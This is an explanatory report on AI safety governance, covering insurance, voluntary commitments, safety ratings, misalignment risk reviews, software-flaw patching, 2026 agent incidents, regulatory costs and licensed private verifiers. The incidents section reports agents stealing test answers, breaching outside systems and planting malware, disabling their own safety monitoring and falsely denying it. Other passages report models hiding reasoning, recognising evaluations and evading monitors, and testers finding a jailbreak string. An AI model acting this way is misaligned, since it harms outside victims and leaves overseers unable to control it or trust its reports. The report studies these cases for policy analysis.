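State regulators could also make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI, as the Lloyd's insurance market did for cyber risk from 2019. Insurers have no reason to inspect a risk they do not know they cover, and the group that sketched the AI backstop estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies that do not mention that exposure and whose premiums do not reflect it.

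### Signs that insurers are making AI safer

Insurers could reduce claims by excluding AI from their policies, so lower claims would not show that they had improved safety. Researchers would have to count accidents whether or not a policy covered them, and compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. They would also need to account for the fact that careful companies may be more willing to accept inspections. If one state made cover compulsory and a similar state did not, comparing the change in accidents in the two states would provide better evidence.

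*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but had little effect on frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse.

There are too few frontier developers for that kind of comparison, so the evidence would have to come from their contracts and decisions. It would be a good sign if two developers of similar size paid very different premiums because one had better safeguards, or if a developer delayed a model until it had fixed a fault that its insurer found. An insurer that offered OpenAI several billion dollars of cover after inspecting its models would also be risking its own money on that inspection, which cyber insurers didn't have to do when they relied on questionnaires.

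## How far voluntary action and technical safeguards have reduced risk

No insurer has yet staked billions on its own inspection of a frontier AI developer, so outsiders have to judge these companies mostly by what they publish and by the accidents that become public. This evidence is patchy, but there is now enough to test whether competition and engineering make AI safer without much help from the law.

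### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside each company try to make its models misbehave, to report what the models could and could not do, and to protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The companies faced no penalty if they broke these promises.

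In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

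A zero meant the researchers had found no public evidence, so some companies probably did more than their scores suggest. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose its defences against theft. Some of the companies hardly develop models, and Apple had less than six months to act before the cut-off.

The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no way to monitor what companies did. They suggest that six months after making such a promise, companies publish a report on what they did to keep it.

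### The 2026 safety ratings

More recent ratings cover a wider range of safety practices. In July 2026 a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
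|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 of 9 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Competition seems to have produced more openness than preparation for the worst risks. This may be because customers can read a safety report but cannot tell whether a company is ready for a catastrophe that has never happened.

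The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the panel graded company practices, which indicate harm only indirectly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that a score does not certify how safely a particular model performs. An attacker could still use the top-rated company's model against a hospital.

The reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

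### A shelved model and an abandoned pledge

OpenAI has given the best recent example of voluntary restraint. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks to isolate and monitor its systems better, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Earlier that month, it had said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

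In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although no law required it to. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

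The benefit is harder to measure. The decision kept a worse model off the market, and customers may have waited only about a month longer for a new one, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the successor was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was already selling. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. The successor took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention problems that had blocked its work.

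Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, as the two-developer game predicts. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company replaced that policy on 24 February, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

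The new policy relies on published goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. Anthropic had met at least one of the goals by October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system to look for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, and had compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to find them. But Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success, and it can change the policy at any time. It issued three further versions by the end of May.

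Critics have accused Anthropic of abandoning its principles. Amodei replied in October by listing steps that he said had cost the company money, such as installing strict biological safeguards and supporting California's safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei also cited delaying the company's Mythos model and refusing to sell to businesses based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly but thinks Anthropic's safety culture is still inadequate.

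Promises have therefore been a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI withheld a model after weakening its commitments, and Anthropic made expensive choices in the same year that it dropped its pledge. This is somewhat encouraging about the people in charge, but precautions give a hospital little protection if a company can drop them when they become too expensive. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says Anthropic has avoided a more severe incident partly through luck.

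One lasting effect of voluntary policies has been on legislation. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Once companies had worked out what a safety plan might contain, legislators could require one.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" previously. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in many cases.

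METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

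The reason for the low rating matters because models keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that it would be able to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. Anyone who relies on a model's weakness for safety therefore needs better safeguards ready before the model gets stronger.

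Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from this acceleration was low in July, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

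METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier trial of METR's methods in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part. Outsiders know more about the risks because of this cooperation, and they also know more about the failures. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological threats. A safeguard can be documented, and even work well in tests, while part of it is missing in practice.

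### Looking inside a model

Developers mostly monitor a model by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only if the written reasoning contains the important steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

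A model may also behave better when it detects a test. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that it found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good results in such tests are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

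Interpretability research offers another way to monitor models, by examining the activity inside a neural network as it runs. This may help when a model's own account of what it is doing is unreliable. Anthropic's team had hoped to explain the network's mechanisms completely but found this difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

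The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools with its working models, and its researchers use interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools can catch some problems that other monitors miss, though they cannot yet show that a model has no hidden intention to cause harm.

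This is progress for people who see safety as an engineering problem. But the older methods may be getting worse while the new ones are still immature, so even with better tools, developers may not be able to see more of what their models are doing than they could a year ago.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

The d/acc strategy depends on defenders benefiting more than attackers, which is easiest to measure in software security. More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

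The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the total number of flaws is much larger, so there are more attacks. If the percentage applies to every flaw on record, attackers exploited about 1,400 in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. However, most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and an attacker with a good AI model might have found them first. AI has given defenders a chance to repair a great deal of weak software.

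Some companies have taken that chance. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft has engineers to make the repairs and a system for sending them to customers.

Much of the software that hospitals use comes from smaller suppliers or volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the combined total was marked as fixed. The true share could be higher if maintainers had fixed flaws without Anthropic updating its list, and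 they would have had little time to fix recently reported flaws.

Even a repaired program protects nobody until people install the new version. A hospital may first have to test an update to check that it does not disable a scanner or a drug pump. With AI, finding flaws takes much less effort, but testing and installing repairs still take people's time. A hospital that cannot keep up could face attacks before it benefits from the technology.

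### The agent incidents of 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June. The consequences ranged from false statements inside the company to break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also reported incidents.

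| Incident | Consequence | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | They stole answers to a test | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June | The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the breach "completely unacceptable" | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring in two cases | OpenAI lost some oversight, and one agent falsely denied what it had done | OpenAI described the cases on 20 October |
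| Anthropic's models gained access to outsiders' systems in four incidents | The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another | Anthropic searched its records, and found the fourth case later |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in British tests | They tried to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into public software | The UK's AI Security Institute recorded them |

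Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the details of the Medicare breach. ABC News reported the monitoring cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought its agents might simply have been too persistent because they had taken routine instructions as permission, but it had no satisfying explanation. The British institute's 19 actions, only two of which involved an OpenAI model, are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

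None of these incidents caused a known catastrophe, but they show that agents can cause trouble outside a company before its staff notice, and that the victims may wait months to hear about it. The three-month delay over the Medicare portal would have mattered much more if the agent had damaged patients' records.

Anthropic found its fourth incident after an outside request led it to notice a gap in its own search. The company had first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. Staff noticed only in August, while preparing material for METR, that this search had missed some records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

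Companies also influence how the public interprets an incident. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a technical mistake, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz includes the letter in a critic's list of the company's failings, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

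The number of published cases is a poor measure of whether agents are becoming safer, because it rises when a company searches harder or becomes more honest. The cases may be concentrated in May and June because OpenAI's later safeguards worked, or because the company had not yet found or published more recent cases.

### What stronger law might have changed

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, but it was already under legal and commercial pressure. California's disclosure law was in force, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers the month before. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over several deaths and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody knows whether it would have released the model without those pressures. A stricter law might have stopped the project earlier, or it might have added paperwork without changing the decision.

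Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge suggests that it would have been more willing to keep a promise that also bound its competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators. But a company that wants to keep up with its rivals has a reason to blame the lack of regulation, so Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence of how it would act under a different law.

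Comparing countries does not solve the problem either. The Future of Life Institute notes that Europe's leading AI company, Mistral, came last in the safety ratings even though the EU leads in regulating AI. But the AI Act also covers American companies that sell models in Europe, so Mistral's rivals had the same duties. The panel published the ratings in July, before the European Commission could fine any of the companies.

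A better comparison would follow similar developers before and after a law changed for only some of them. Illinois will require outside audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million from 2028. Starting in 2027, independent testers could look for the same kinds of fault at companies above and below that threshold and count how many each company fixed within three months. If the share fixed rose from 40% to 70% at the larger developers and from 40% to 50% at the smaller ones, the smaller developers' improvement would suggest that 10 points came from better tools or public pressure, leaving about 20 points as the estimated effect of the audits.

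The testers would have to be independent. Otherwise, a law that makes companies report more faults could make those companies look less safe. Even with independent testers, the estimate would be rough because few developers have revenue near $500 million, the larger ones may start improving before 2028, and the smaller ones may copy them.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing safeguards within a single company. The AI Act clearly covers models on the market, but lawyers dispute whether it covers models still in research. If OpenAI's protections for released models had improved much faster than those for its research models after August 2026, the threat of fines would be one plausible reason. Researchers would have to allow for the break-ins, which gave the company other reasons to secure its test environments that summer. They would also need internal records from before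 and after August 2026, and developers currently decide who sees them.

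## What regulation costs and whether it can keep up

Legislators also need to know what stronger laws would cost. Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured this well, so both sides cite evidence from older laws. Of these, economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) most closely. Since May 2018 it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

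### What happened to apps and startups under the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, so the loss included popular apps as well as obscure ones. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

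Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had probably removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced stricter technical requirements, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years. The store had lost more than half a million apps by the end of April 2018, before the GDPR took effect. Developers on Apple's store had to obey the same law, but that store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before.

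Apple is an imperfect comparison because it charges developers a yearly fee and so had fewer abandoned apps to lose. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, which provides evidence that does not depend on Google's clear-out. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably eliminated some useful apps, but far fewer than a third.

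Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, and it was largest in the first six months.

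A fall in investment relative to another region can exaggerate the damage if investors move money there. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month, and investors moved 13 of Europe's to the United States. Europe would have lost 13% of its deals, but its total of 87 would be 23% below the US total of 113.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared how the gap in venture investment between data-heavy industries and others changed in Europe with how it changed in the United States. A slump that hit all European industries equally would not affect the result. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. European investors may have replaced some of that money.

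The GDPR's costs fell more heavily on smaller companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), which the bank Citi funded, found that profits fell by 8% at companies exposed to the GDPR. The drop was nearly twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Johnson's review of GDPR studies, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), reports that many researchers found greater harm to smaller companies.

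Johnson also points out that economists have measured the law's costs much better than its benefits. He cites a survey in which Polish university students valued four of their new data rights at a combined €6.50 a month. If all of the EU's roughly 450 million people valued them the same way, the rights would be worth about €35 billion a year. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but even a fraction of that benefit would matter, and a study that counts only lost apps leaves it out.

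### What AI laws might cost

The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, from a two-person app company to Google. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller companies like those that suffered under the GDPR are exempt from them. The GDPR also restricted the data that many companies used to earn money from advertising, whereas a developer that publishes a safety plan under the state laws can still sell the same model.

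The precedent is more relevant to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses than to licensing. Those rules can apply to a small company selling software that sorts job applications, while licensing would affect few companies but could stop them from selling a product.

Direct estimates of what AI laws cost are much weaker evidence than the GDPR studies. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, by a critic at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, used leading language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that the final law's main duties cover.

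The critic opposed the bill, so had no reason to prefer a low figure. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls existing estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" and tests language models as a possible improvement. But the models may have repeated official figures from their training data. The estimated hours also exclude delays to an AI model's release and the fees New York will charge developers to fund its enforcement office.

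The best-known official figure in Europe comes from the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), which says that a package of changes could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission was promoting the package, so it had a reason to make the savings look large. The package also changes data and cybersecurity laws, so the figure does not show how much of the burden comes from the AI Act.

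### Europe's late standards

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties in that chapter took effect on schedule in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the technical standards for complying with them were not ready.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee in 2021 to write the standards for the EU AI Act. By October 2025 the committee was so far behind that the two bodies took emergency measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. Even then, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the duties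 covered by the standards were due to start. One of the main standards, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing deadlines in the AI Act. Under the final amendment, stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring software have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* cites late standards as the main reason for moving the first deadline. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

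Opponents can fairly say that the EU imposed detailed duties years before anyone had agreed how to meet them. The first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Supporters can reply that the EU recognised the problem and changed the law in about eight months. The same amendment also tightened the law to address a new harm. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the amendment bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people.

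The EU can correct a law fairly quickly, but it is slow to write the technical detail. It did better with general-purpose models, where a voluntary code supplies the detail and is easier to revise.

Correcting a law at the last minute puts companies that prepared for it at a disadvantage. A company that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early that a competitor saved by ignoring the deadline. If the EU postpones the rules again, companies will learn to put off preparing.

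### Whether large developers shape the rules or gain from them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Andreessen fears that large AI developers will welcome heavy rules because startups cannot afford to follow them. But in March 2025, some of the largest developers asked the White House for lighter rules. Abiri quotes their submissions, in which OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

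New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it was signed into law. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes a bill with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors complain of "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Sponsors tend to emphasize how hard they had to fight, but the lower penalties are consistent with their account.

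The threshold also changed. The bill would have covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, even if it had no revenue. The final law's main duties depend on revenue, which spares well-funded startups that have little to sell yet. A large developer hoping to burden new rivals would have preferred the original bill, so the change looks more like an industry weakening a rule than incumbents using one against startups.

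Large companies can also gain from a rule they did not ask for. Johnson reports that after the GDPR took effect, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers and tended to keep the biggest, which made the market more concentrated. Legislators who worry about capture should therefore consider how a rule affects competition as well as who lobbied for it.

Few outsiders follow how experts write technical standards. A large developer can pay engineers to attend committee meetings for years, which a patients' group usually cannot. A complainant in a European Ombudsman case had questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the AI Act's standards committee. CEN-CENELEC answers such concerns by pointing to the committee's unusually wide participation, which includes small businesses, academics and campaign groups. But its emergency plan gave the most delayed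 drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. That probably saved time, but it also gave those experts more influence.

### Fifty sets of state laws

Developers' main complaint about state laws is that complying with fifty of them would be far harder than complying with one. How much harder depends on how similar the laws are. Suppose each state passed a law that took 2,810 hours to follow, which is AEI's highest estimate. If the laws had nothing in common, a developer would need 140,500 hours, or about 70 full-time employees. If the other 49 states copied the first state's law and each added 10% of the original work, the developer would need about 16,600 hours, or roughly eight employees.

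So far the frontier laws are closer to the second case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says that New York's amendments narrowed the differences from California's law after people raised concerns about a patchwork. Where the states still differ, such as on how soon to report an incident, a developer can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. That would not work if one state required something another prohibited. Such conflicts are more likely among the hundreds of state bills on subjects such as hiring and chatbots than among three similar disclosure laws.

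In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and directed officials to consider a national framework. DLA Piper (2025) thought the California and New York laws might influence that framework. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. New York enacted the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois followed with a stricter law in July.

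Supporters of state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, argues that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, and that New York has already dealt with the same problem in cybersecurity by setting minimum standards.

One national law that protected people at least as well as the state laws do would be simpler for everybody. Until Congress passes one, removing the state laws would save developers some paperwork but would not help a hospital facing an attack.

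### Dropping rules to win a race

Some opponents of regulation worry more about losing to China than about paperwork. Abiri calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers significantly, and being first improves national security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

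He doubts that a lead would last because Chinese models caught up with American ones so quickly. On the second condition, he points out that China has rules of its own. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. But these rules are partly about political content, so they do not show that China takes the same precautions against catastrophes.

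Abiri also cites evidence that regulators can work quickly. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been better companies to begin with. American drug approval is a more useful example. The median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, when companies started paying fees to fund the reviewers. A regulator with enough staff can evidently be much faster, although drug companies still spend years on trials before a review begins. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are expensive, and cites research finding that American banking rules passed after the 2008 financial crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

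The third condition leads to Abiri's main conclusion. Suppose the United States drops its safety rules and its developers gain three months. China then drops its own rules and catches up. Neither country has gained on the other, but hospitals in both now face attackers who can use models with weaker safeguards. Abiri calls this outcome mutually assured deregulation.

AI spreads quickly, which also limits what one country's rules can achieve. If a foreign developer can match an American model within months and release it without safeguards, a criminal can use the foreign model instead. The American rule would still give hospitals a few months to repair their software, which is valuable if they use the time. Abiri's argument supports only rules that reduce danger. Dropping a form that doesn't reduce danger would save developers some time without making anyone less safe.

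### What should change each side's mind

Critics who expect frontier laws to stifle AI should reconsider if developers' records show that compliance takes a few thousand hours a year, and if companies nearing $500 million in revenue keep growing as fast as before. Supporters who expect the laws to burden developers very little should reconsider if companies start holding their revenue just below that threshold, or if the rules regularly delay model releases by months. A delay would be more worthwhile if the developer used it to fix a model that could escape its test environment than if it spent the time waiting for a signature.

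If the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027 with the standards in place, the argument that law can never keep up with AI will be weaker. If the EU postpones them a second time, supporters of the law would find it hard to describe the delay as a correction.

The new dates also allow a better study of costs than the GDPR did. For eight months, the high-risk duties will cover hiring software but not AI in medical devices. If investment in European hiring startups fell relative to investment in medical AI startups during that time, and no such gap opened in the United States, the duties would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to start measuring well before December 2027 because investors know the dates in advance, and deals for consumer-facing companies had already fallen significantly before the GDPR took effect. Researchers would also need to count how many applicants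 the software wrongly rejected before and after the duties began. Otherwise, they would again know much more about the losses to companies than about the benefits to the public.

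## Private verifiers licensed by government

Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield propose that government decide what regulation must achieve and that licensed private companies compete to work out how. The proposal is meant to avoid long delays. The EU, for example, took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to bring one of the main technical standards into force. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out the first version while Clark was at OpenAI, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) developed it further. Clark has a stake in the outcome because he later co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these companies' services.

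### What governments and standards bodies each lack

Hadfield and Clark think governments suffer from a "technical deficit", meaning that their AI rules lack the detail engineers need to comply. Canada's toy regulations have this kind of detail. Doll fabric held at 45 degrees fails if it catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A toymaker can run that test, but nobody has written an equivalent for whether an AI model is "robust" or "explainable".

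Governments usually hope that standards bodies will answer the technical questions their rules leave open. But under the main international standard for managing AI, a company chooses its own objectives, such as fairness, and assesses itself against them, so it still has to answer the hard ones itself.

Even a more detailed standard would leave what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit", because private experts would be settling political questions. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for the steam boilers that kept exploding on riverboats. That didn't need a vote, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented. But AI often forces a choice between things people value, such as keeping a tool from criminals and leaving it available to a hospital's security staff. Engineers have no special authority to decide how to weigh these against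 each other.

The public can also have trouble getting access to the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, and the licence forbade them to share copies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that standards must be free to read if EU law treats following them as a way to comply.

China's experience suggests that the technical deficit is not inevitable. Hadfield and Clark report that a Chinese standard requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An official body set these thresholds fairly quickly, and they are easy to check. However, a model could pass and still help a criminal who phrased a question in a way the testers had not tried.

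### One developer's path through a regulatory market

In a regulatory market, every developer the law covers must hire a licensed private regulator. The private regulator does more than the outside auditors that Illinois will require. It writes requirements, tests whether the developer meets them and can impose penalties.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this could work for the danger that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license companies whose methods justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins, even if the terrorists attacked its safeguards with the best available techniques. At first the experts would have to judge case by case what counts as high confidence, but they could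 add precise measurements as they learned more.

Suppose three testing companies win licences. A developer compares their prices and turnaround times and signs a contract with one. The testers attack its new model, perhaps using another AI system to generate thousands of strange prompts, and find that a string of apparently meaningless characters makes it answer requests it would normally refuse. The developer has to fix the fault and submit the model again. If it refused, the testing company could fine it. The first version of Clark and Hadfield's proposal would also let private regulators revoke a developer's licence to operate.

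Officials meanwhile check the testing company. They might attack some of the models it has approved to see whether the safeguards hold. If too many fail, they can attach conditions to the company's licence, suspend it or revoke it. The developer would then have to hire one of the other two companies and might have to pay to have its model retested.

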